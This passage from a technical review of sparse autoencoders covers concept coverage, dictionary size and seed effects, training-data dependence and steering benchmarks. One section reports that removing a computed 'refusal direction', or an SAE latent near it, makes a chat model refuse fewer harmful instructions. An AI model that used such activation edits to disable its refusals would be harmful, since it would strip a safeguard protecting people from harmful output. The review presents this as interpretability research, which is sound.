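Rocchi and colleagues checked this by using each dictionary to rebuild the other. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the random dictionary covered 0.51 of the trained one, while the trained one covered only 0.14 of the random one. This supports their account that the random cone is wider, but 0.51 is well short of the complete containment their formal argument assumes.

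Coverage also depends on the SAE's settings. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an SAE with 8,192 latents had a coverage of 0.05 when 0.12% of them could be active at once, and 0.96 when 10% could. R² stayed between 0.74 and 0.79 across all the settings tested. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained SAE of the same size to compare it with, and even then a higher figure is not clearly better.

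The researchers use three kinds of measure besides coverage. The first is R². The second checks whether the most active latents on an image correspond to the bottleneck's most active concepts. The third finds the supervised concept closest to each latent, by direction and by activation, and averages the correlations. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the trained SAE does better on all three.

None of these measures shows which concepts are missing. R² is computed from all the latents together, and Rocchi and colleagues prove that it can be perfect even when no latent resembles any concept. It can also be high for an untrained SAE, as the CUB figures show. The third measure averages over latents, so a concept that no latent matches does not lower it, and a dictionary in which every latent matched "dog" would score perfectly. As with the label counts, finding missing concepts would require starting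 from each concept and looking for a latent that matches it.

### Telling a lost concept from a scattered one

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from training probes for the same concept on the raw activation x, on a few latents, and on the reconstruction x̂. The reconstruction is useful because it contains only what the latents pass on. A linear probe on it computes

w·x̂ + c = w·(W_dec z + b_pre) + c = (W_decᵀ w)·z + a constant

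which is also a linear probe on the code z. So if a probe can read the concept from x̂, the latents jointly contain it. A probe on x̂ also needs only d weights, while a probe on all the latents needs M, which is too many to fit reliably when M is 65,536 and there are a few hundred examples.

| Raw activation x | A few latents | Reconstruction x̂ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fail | Fails | No evidence that the SAE is at fault |
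| Succeeds | Succeed | Succeeds | The SAE represents the concept |
| Succeeds | Fail | Succeeds | The SAE scattered the concept over many latents |
| Succeeds | Fail | Fails | The SAE lost the concept |

The last pattern needs one more check, because z may contain information that x̂ does not. An SAE usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so different codes can produce the same reconstruction. If there are enough examples to train a probe on all the latents, and that probe also fails, the evidence that information was lost is much stronger.

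Strands in the protein model are a good example of a concept scattered across latents. At the output of the part that processes the protein sequence, the raw probe had an F1 of 0.82 and the best single latent had 0.51. Across the concepts tested, probes on all 2,048 latents recovered about 97% of the raw probes' F1 there, but only about 82% in the part that generates the three-dimensional structure, where the SAE seems to have lost some information too.

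Suppose the engineer's sarcasm probe has an AUC of 0.95 on raw activations, while the five best latents together reach 0.70. If the probe on x̂ reaches 0.94, the information is still in the code, and a larger group of latents may recover it. If it reaches only 0.72, relabelling or regrouping latents is unlikely to help. The engineer should confirm either result on messages from another source and in other languages, since the harmful-intent and "living room" results both looked much better on familiar data.

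## Experiments that change the dictionary's size, seed or training data

Probes can show that an SAE lost a concept, but not why. To find the cause, researchers train several SAEs on the same model and change one thing at a time, such as the number of latents, the random starting weights, or the training text. The results also help users decide whether training another SAE is worthwhile.

### How common a concept has to be

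In an early study of this kind, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs of different sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They looked for latents that represent particular cities, chemical elements and other familiar things.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-century physicists with Feynman as one example did not count, but one of mid-century physicists and "especially" Feynman was just specific enough. Starting from the concept avoids a problem with counting labels, which can miss a concept when its label uses a synonym. A concept can still fail this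 test because the description is poor or because its latent was not among the top five.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE, which had about 34 million latents. Either the SAE has no latents for the other boroughs or the search missed them.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts were single words with one main meaning, and their frequency was counted in text similar to the SAE's training data. The counts are imperfect because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not, and larger SAEs had latents for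 rarer concepts.

A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table gives this frequency for each SAE.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 per billion tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 per billion tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 per billion tokens |

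The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but the threshold is only about 12 times lower because most of the additional latents are dead.

Suppose a street name occurs once in a billion tokens, which is about 80 times too rare for an even chance of having a latent in the largest SAE. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to give the street that chance. If 65% of latents were again dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. If an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues assume for this estimate, training would also take about 80 times as much text as the largest SAE needs.

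The count of dead latents may include some that represent very rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample that size.

The rule predicts when a concept gets its own latent, but several latents together can represent a concept that has none. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The rule is also based on concepts whose frequency a word search can measure. The researchers found a latent for sarcasm, but a word search can't measure how often people are sarcastic.

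The study also does not establish what causes the pattern. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so a word that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. A rare concept may lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text, or because the model represents it weakly. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed, as later experiments did.

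### New concepts or finer versions of old ones

A larger SAE has more latents, but some of them may only subdivide concepts that a smaller one already represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to tell the difference. They add the output of one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent contributes something the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing. For example, if the activation is 2 units along some direction and the smaller SAE already reconstructs it perfectly, adding a latent that contributes another 2 units raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

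The direction of the new latent largely predicts which of these will happen. Leask and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On GPT-2 small, the latents they called novel, whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7, tended to reduce the error.

In a comparison between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, the larger SAE had 657 novel latents. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its overall error by almost 10%.

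Two SAEs of the same size could also differ by chance. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so only about 6% would look novel. The 657 novel latents are 43% of the larger dictionary, so most of them are due to its size. But a novel latent is a direction that improves reconstruction, and it may not match any concept on a user's list.

Some of the latents that were not novel resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine latents, one per combination, so that only one fires. This code is sparser, but a user who wants "blue" must combine three latents.

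A second SAE can be used to look for latents that combine several concepts. One trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

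Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect broad concepts to reappear in larger dictionaries, but only if enough latents can be active at once. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, about the same number were active at nearly every dictionary size, with an average of 42 in the dictionary of 3,072 latents and 44 in the dictionary of 98,304. The two results therefore need not conflict.

Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could classify examples in eight labelled datasets, and found that the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied between datasets. They recommend trying several sizes for each task.

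### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an SAE's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

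Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A legal researcher who wanted this concept could have found it in one run and missed it in the other.

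Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended the comparison to 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. On average, about 75% did, but most latents recurred in either nearly all of the SAEs or almost none.

The three studies report very different amounts of overlap:

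| Study | Model | SAE type | Latents | Directions compared | Share with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | 768 to 98,304 | Decoder | 94% |

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They also found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. Their test is stricter because it requires encoder directions to match too. The model also matters, and the studies differ in several of these ways at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much each one contributes.

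Agreement between public SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Finding a concept in two of them is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two independent runs.

An SAE can sometimes represent a concept even when none of its latents matches another SAE's latent for that concept. Suppose one SAE has three latents along perpendicular directions, and another has a latent that points equally between them. This latent counts as unmatched because its similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, but the first SAE can rebuild its direction exactly by activating all three latents.

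Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs from different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. The latents they called unstable, which recurred in at most 5% of runs, pointed in different directions from run to run but largely occupied the same part of activation space. The information a user wants may therefore be present in every run, even if only a few runs have a latent that isolates the concept.

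Unstable latents were also rarer, firing on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, and seldom mentioned phrases. Removing unstable latents changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. So most latents that vary between runs probably don't represent concepts users want. The Supreme Court latent is an exception, and a latent's average effect on next-token prediction doesn't reliably show how much a rare safety-relevant concept matters.

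### Pooling several SAEs

If one run misses a concept, another may have it. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and measured the share of latents that appeared in only one SAE. It fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine, and the trend suggested that it would level off well above zero. The unique latents of the nine SAEs add up to about 103,000, more than three times the size of one dictionary. Pooling the dictionaries gives a user more candidates to search, but it adds far fewer concepts than latents if many of those latents divide the same regions in different ways.

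Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways to combine SAEs. The first averages the reconstructions of J SAEs that differ only in their seed:

x̂ = (x̂₁ + x̂₂ + … + x̂_J) / J

This is equivalent to one large SAE whose dictionary contains all J dictionaries side by side, with every latent's value divided by J.

The second method, called boosting, trains the SAEs in sequence. The first learns to reconstruct x, the second learns to reconstruct the remainder, x − x̂₁, and each later SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones have left. The final reconstruction is the sum of all their outputs. Boosting could help with missing concepts because if the first SAE fails to reconstruct sarcasm, for example, that signal stays in the remainder, and the second SAE can learn it without also having to reconstruct what the first already reconstructed well.

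Gadgil and colleagues compared the combined SAEs with a single SAE that had the same total number of latents and similar sparsity. On three language models, combining SAEs improved reconstruction and made the results more consistent between runs. It also improved performance on tasks such as detecting concepts. For the same total number of latents, several smaller SAEs may therefore serve a user better than one large one.

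Gerasimov and colleagues pooled SAEs for a different purpose. They removed near-duplicate latents from the pool, built a new SAE of the original size from the latents that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and was more stable. But this procedure discards the latents that only a few runs found, and a user looking for a rare concept most needs to search those. It would be better for that user to keep the whole pool and test every latent on labelled examples.

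### Training on text that contains the concept

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and changed the SAE's training text. They studied how Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model, represents refusals. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and code, and another on real conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

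The researchers needed a target known to matter to the model, so they used the "refusal direction". Earlier research had shown that removing this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing. The researchers computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones.

They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents of each SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than with one latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important latents fired at the end of harmful or harmless requests, just before the model answers. In the Pile SAE, one of the top three latents fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to track mentions of harm, since it often fired on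 words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared in a request.

The difference also appeared in the model's behaviour. The model refused fewer of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers removed the chat SAE's closest latent direction from its activations than when they removed the Pile SAE's. Removing the chat latent even reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

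Standard measures barely reflected this gap. On chat data, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE 81%. A user who compared only these figures might have chosen the Pile SAE because it was already available.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model using chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using the Pile. These experiments address the question that the Claude study left open. Both chat-model SAEs were trained on the same model, and the researchers changed only the text, so the text must account for the difference between them.

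Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset, on one small model, so they could not measure how much of the gap was due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because it is large and they used ReLU SAEs, which vary less between seeds. They suspect that the Pile SAE lacks a refusal latent because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, but they did not measure this. Chat data also helped less in the study by Smith and colleagues, which tested the harder task of detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

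### Specialised SAEs for rare concepts

Few users have hundreds of millions of tokens about the concepts they need. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a small sample, search a large collection for similar text, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find.

One experiment used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general collection of web pages. Searching by meaning, with a model that turns texts into vectors, produced better training data than searching by keywords. Training the SAE repeatedly on the original sample improved its results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in another format, which suggests that it was learning the sample's style.

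To test whether the specialised SAE represented rarer concepts, the researchers found the ten next tokens that each latent's decoder direction most strongly promotes. They then calculated the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared in at least one latent's top ten. Among rare tokens, this share was much higher for the specialised SAE than for one that had continued training on general web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. Matching output tokens is weaker evidence than showing that a latent separates labelled examples, because a latent can promote the word "boson" without firing on every discussion of bosons.

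Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of N examples. Their alternative, tilted training, minimises

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t L_i)]

where L_i is the loss on example i and t is positive. When t is close to zero, this is almost the average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, and each example has a quarter of the influence on training. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and the fourth example has about 95% of the influence. If that example is the only one with a rare concept, the SAE now has a strong incentive to represent it. The same incentive applies to any example that is hard to reconstruct for other reasons, such as garbled text. The researchers report a cost too. Tilted training represents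 more rare concepts, but ordinary training gives more specialised latents that allow finer control.

A second experiment tested whether specialised SAEs are useful in practice. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied partly on gender. The researchers removed latents connected with gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. SAEs specialised on text similar to five of the biographies increased accuracy by 12.5% on the group the classifier handled worst. The researchers chose which latents to remove using labelled examples from all four groups, which a user in this situation may not have.

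### Leaving a class out of training altogether

If training data decides which concepts get a latent, removing a concept from the data should remove its latent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten image classes. They trained some SAEs on all ten and others on nine, leaving out tench. They put tench back only when selecting and testing groups of latents. Both sets of SAEs used the same image model, DINOv3.

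A single TopK latent detected tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, and the best group of latents still reached 0.80 when it didn't. For ReLU SAEs, removing tench from the training data lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. The group of latents that detected tench in the ReLU SAE trained without it had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

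This result is compatible with the refusal study, where unsuitable training text left the SAE without a good latent, because the two experiments measured different things. Kissane and colleagues tested whether one or a few latents could reconstruct the refusal direction, while Zhang and colleagues tested only whether latents, including larger groups of them, could detect the class. In both cases, suitable data produced one latent that tracked the concept closely, and without such data several latents recovered only part of the concept. In Templeton and colleagues' New York example, several latents also share a concept.

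Tench is also an unusually favourable case. It was the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the others in DINOv3's activations, and a linear classifier did so with almost no errors. A concept closer to its neighbours, as sarcasm is to sincere complaint, may be much harder to recover from latents trained on other things. The researchers also needed labelled pictures of tench to find its group of latents, and someone who did not already suspect that the class was missing would have had no reason to look for that group.

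### Choosing between more latents and better data

For a rare concept that the user can name, finding better data usually takes fewer resources than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text, and a search produces a collection where it occurs once in 100,000. If the rule from the Claude study applied to this collection, the concept would have an even chance of getting its own latent with about 100,000 alive latents, instead of a billion. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because related concepts also become more common in the new collection and compete for the same latents. A very narrow collection may also cause the SAE to split the few concepts it contains into many variants.

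A specialised SAE can perform worse on other kinds of text. On text from the Pile, Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE explained 74% of the variance, compared with 81% for the SAE trained on the Pile. A user whose list of concepts covers medicine, law and customer service may need several specialised SAEs, or a large one trained on a mixture.

A larger dictionary makes sense when users cannot say in advance which concepts matter, because they then have no sample to start a search from. The gain is hard to predict, since some of the new latents will be finer versions or combinations of old ones and others may be dead. Users can instead pool SAEs trained with different seeds. The public SAEs for a model may already provide such a pool, if they did not all start from the same seed.

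Whether a concept gets a latent depends on more than its frequency, so neither remedy is certain to work. The sentence-completion study by Makelov and colleagues suggests that how strongly the model represents the concept also matters.

Once a probe has shown that the chatbot's model represents sarcasm, the engineer who needs a sarcasm latent should collect text similar to the sarcastic messages and continue training the existing SAE on it with two or three different seeds. The engineer should then test the new latents on messages that weren't used to find them. If the best latent in every run still performs far worse than the probe, collecting more text or training a larger dictionary may not be worthwhile.

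## Steering experiments when the wanted concept has no good latent

A missing concept is easier to overlook in steering than in detection, where labelled examples can show that no latent detects it. Turning up almost any latent far enough changes the output, so a user who picks the latent with the closest label may get a related effect and mistake it for the one they wanted.

### From a label to a changed reply

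To steer with a latent, the user first has to choose one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes doing this either by comparing the SAE's codes for texts with and without the concept or by searching the automatic labels. The user then overwrites the latent's value, decodes the edited code and runs the later layers on the result.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) edits the latent at every token. After decoding, it adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, so the edit only shifts the activation along the latent's decoder direction. Some researchers pass on the decoded activation alone. This drops whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model's output can change even if they don't edit a latent.

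A missing concept is hard to suppress if it is mostly in the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If sarcasm is mostly there, holding latents at zero won't remove it, because adding the remainder back passes the sarcasm on to later layers. Dropping the remainder would remove the sarcasm, but also everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct.

A missing concept causes trouble at the first step. Suppose the toy SAE has no sarcasm latent, so the engineer uses the complaint latent instead. Its direction is (0, 1), and the sarcasm direction is (0.6, 0.8). Raising the latent by 5 moves the activation 4 units towards sarcasm and 3 units in a perpendicular direction, towards more complaint and less praise. The replies may become gloomy instead of sarcastic. If the latent's cosine similarity to the wanted direction is only 0.3, each unit of movement towards the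 concept comes with about 3.2 units of movement perpendicular to it.

Real latents also have effects that are narrower than their labels or unrelated to them. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent labelled "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. A latent labelled "cavalry" produced a sentence about a hungry horse, and one labelled "equipment" produced advice about shoes. In the image SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues audited, one latent labelled "toiletries" made a model answer "kitchen", and another with the same label made it answer "strawberry". These results don't prove that the SAEs lacked these concepts, since another latent might have worked better, but someone who relied on the label would have got the wrong effect.

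### Steering towards concepts that already have a label

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on 500 concepts. Each method has to make the model include a concept in its replies to ordinary instructions, most of which are unrelated to the concept. For example, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which builds on the same data, the model has to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* while including terms related to online gambling.

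A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. For example, a fluent reply that follows the instruction but only partly expresses the concept scores 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

These are the average scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with the activation methods applied at one of two layers:

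| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

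For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. The difference-of-means vector is computed the way Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction. SAE latents performed worst. Choosing the latent that best separates labelled examples worked no better than choosing one by its label, so a latent that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well.

The 500 concepts come from the automatic labels of the SAEs' own latents, published on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Every concept therefore has a latent that is supposed to match it, which should favour SAEs, but they still did badly. The benchmark provides little evidence about missing concepts, because nobody chose concepts independently of the SAEs and then tested steering on those without a matching latent. Some of the labels are probably wrong, so the SAE may lack some of the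 requested concepts. The scores don't distinguish these cases from latents that track their concept well but steer badly.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the low scores come partly from choosing the wrong latents. They start by finding the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," turn the latent up strongly, and look for whichever of those 20 tokens now ranks highest among the possible next tokens. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

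(1 − r/V) × p

The latent's output score is this value minus the same value without steering. On a neutral opening, the unsteered value is usually close to zero, and r/V is tiny for a highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the probability of the promoted token with steering.

One latent in Gemma 2 promotes forms of "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another latent fires on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model's layers, while latents in the first half mainly reflected the input.

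When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score on *AxBench* was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, close to LoRA and nearly three times the original SAE score at layer 20. Part of that improvement did not come from filtering, because their rerun without a filter scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Compared with that rerun, filtering closed about a third of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and about an eighth at layer 31.

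The filter also works by dropping concepts. If the latent for "casinos" has a low output score, that concept is left out of the SAE's average, while the published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. A user who needs "casinos" still has no good latent for it. The output score also doesn't measure whether a latent produces the wanted concept. A latent labelled "sarcasm" that reliably makes the model write about hair would pass the filter. A latent that does make replies sarcastic might fail, because few words are specific to sarcasm.

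*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* proposes selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence about its next token. In its simplest form, this is the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely token. If turning up a latent raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. The researchers select latents that cause large changes in either direction. For Gemma 2 9B, SAEs averaged 0.142 without selection, 0.255 when selected by output score and 0.289 by this criterion. For Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.133, 0.233 and 0.328. The researchers tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best group for each SAE, which probably raises this criterion's scores somewhat. The criterion also doesn't account for which concept the user wants.

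Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to latents that fired often on posts with that tag. With these labels, steering on several forums scored about as well as the published LoRA result, though still below prompting. Dropping the requirement for a minimum output score made little difference. Bad labels therefore seem to explain much of the original result. However, they considered only tags with enough posts and kept the 50 best matches, so they chose concepts the SAE represents well. They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

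### Whether interpretable latents steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAEs with clearer labels are also better for steering, using 90 SAEs for three language models. Each SAE gets one interpretability score, based on how well a language model can predict when the SAE's latents fire, and one steering score, averaged over 100 labelled latents.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of SAEs by interpretability matches their ranking by steering performance. It is the share of SAE pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Across the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. After the researchers selected latents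 by their effect on confidence, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These figures compare whole SAEs, but Kulkarni and colleagues compared individual latents in the image SAE whose labels they had counted. They showed LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, a blank white image and asked for one word describing it. Before it answered, they set a single latent to a high value across the whole image and decoded the result. They defined a latent's steerability as the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the latent's CLIP-Dissect label, and its interpretability as the CLIP-Dissect score for that label. The labels here came from the Broden list.

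They first divided the 65,536 latents into four groups, based on whether each of the two scores was above or below its average. They then repeated the analysis with a lower steerability threshold, the average score of the model's own neurons without an SAE.

| Group of latents | Both cuts at the average | Steerability cut at the neurons' average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% | 29.1% |
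| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 17.9% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that few latents are useful for both interpretation and steering. But requiring above-average scores on both would probably select a minority of latents however good the SAE was. About 39% of latents were above average on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so if the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both. The actual figure is only slightly higher. With the lower cutoff, the expected share is 28% and the actual share is 29%. The scores are therefore almost independent, which is more useful to know than how many latents do well on both.

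The 18.8% amounts to 12,348 latents, or about ten for every concept on the Broden list. A user needs to know how many concepts have at least one such latent, which the percentages don't show. The test also penalizes latents with bad labels. If a latent labelled "zebra" makes LLaVA answer "stripes", the latent scores lower even though its effect is clear and repeatable.

Steering a concept may work in one model but not in another. Kulkarni and colleagues added trained units for 1,329 concepts to the SAEs of LLaVA and UnCLIP, an image generator. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two models was only 0.06. The models use different versions of CLIP, and the researchers scored LLaVA on words and UnCLIP on pictures, so some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Even so, users should test steering in the model they intend to use.

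### Prompting

When no latent matches the wanted concept, the easiest alternative is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Prompting needs no SAE or labelled training data, and it scored far above the other methods on *AxBench*.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. It measured how strongly each reply expressed the concept, along with side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The concepts came from the same label lists as *AxBench*, but prompting doesn't depend on the SAE, so the prompting results are more likely to carry over to a concept the SAE lacks.

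Prompting also works better than activation methods for detailed requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested concepts at three levels of detail. Activation methods could match prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the finer two, while prompting did about equally well at all three. This is relevant because the concepts missing from dictionaries are often specific.

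A customer's message may override a prompt, and a prompt has no setting for making its effect slightly stronger or weaker.

### Vectors from labelled examples

A steering vector has an adjustable strength. The simplest kind is the difference of means, which requires examples with and without the concept but no training. *AxBench* supplies 144 training examples per concept, and one person could collect that many for sarcasm. The resulting vectors beat SAE latents at layer 20, but only barely at layer 31. A trained vector such as ReFT-r1 did much better with the same data, but it requires a training run for each concept.

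Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest why a fixed vector falls short of a prompt. They compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore learns where to push:

x_new = x + α × ReLU(w·x + b) × v

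Here v is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine how much of v to add at each token. Training makes the edited model imitate replies that a prompt has produced, so the method needs a prompt that works at least some of the time.

Heyman and Vandeputte report that steering with a learned vector compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a version that edits every layer raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but also caused more damage elsewhere. The two results are compatible because the only side effects *AxBench* checks for are losses of fluency and instruction-following. A company that wants the strongest effect might choose the learned vector, but prompting would be safer if it also needs accurate answers.

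### Combining latents

If several latents share a concept, a user can steer with the sum of their decoder directions. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, built steering vectors this way from groups of 100 to 1,500 latents, chosen by comparing the codes of contrasting examples. Results didn't improve steadily as the groups grew. Replacing half of the top 100 latents with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering, so the rankings only roughly predict which latents steer well.

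One reason is feature splitting, which can cause a helpful narrow latent to rank low. Liu and colleagues therefore supplement each high-ranked latent with the latents whose directions are most similar to it, giving these less weight. The table shows success rates with and without this step. "Best latents" means the best of four ranking methods.

| Task and model | No steering | Difference of means | Probe direction | Best latents | Best latents with neighbours |
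|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
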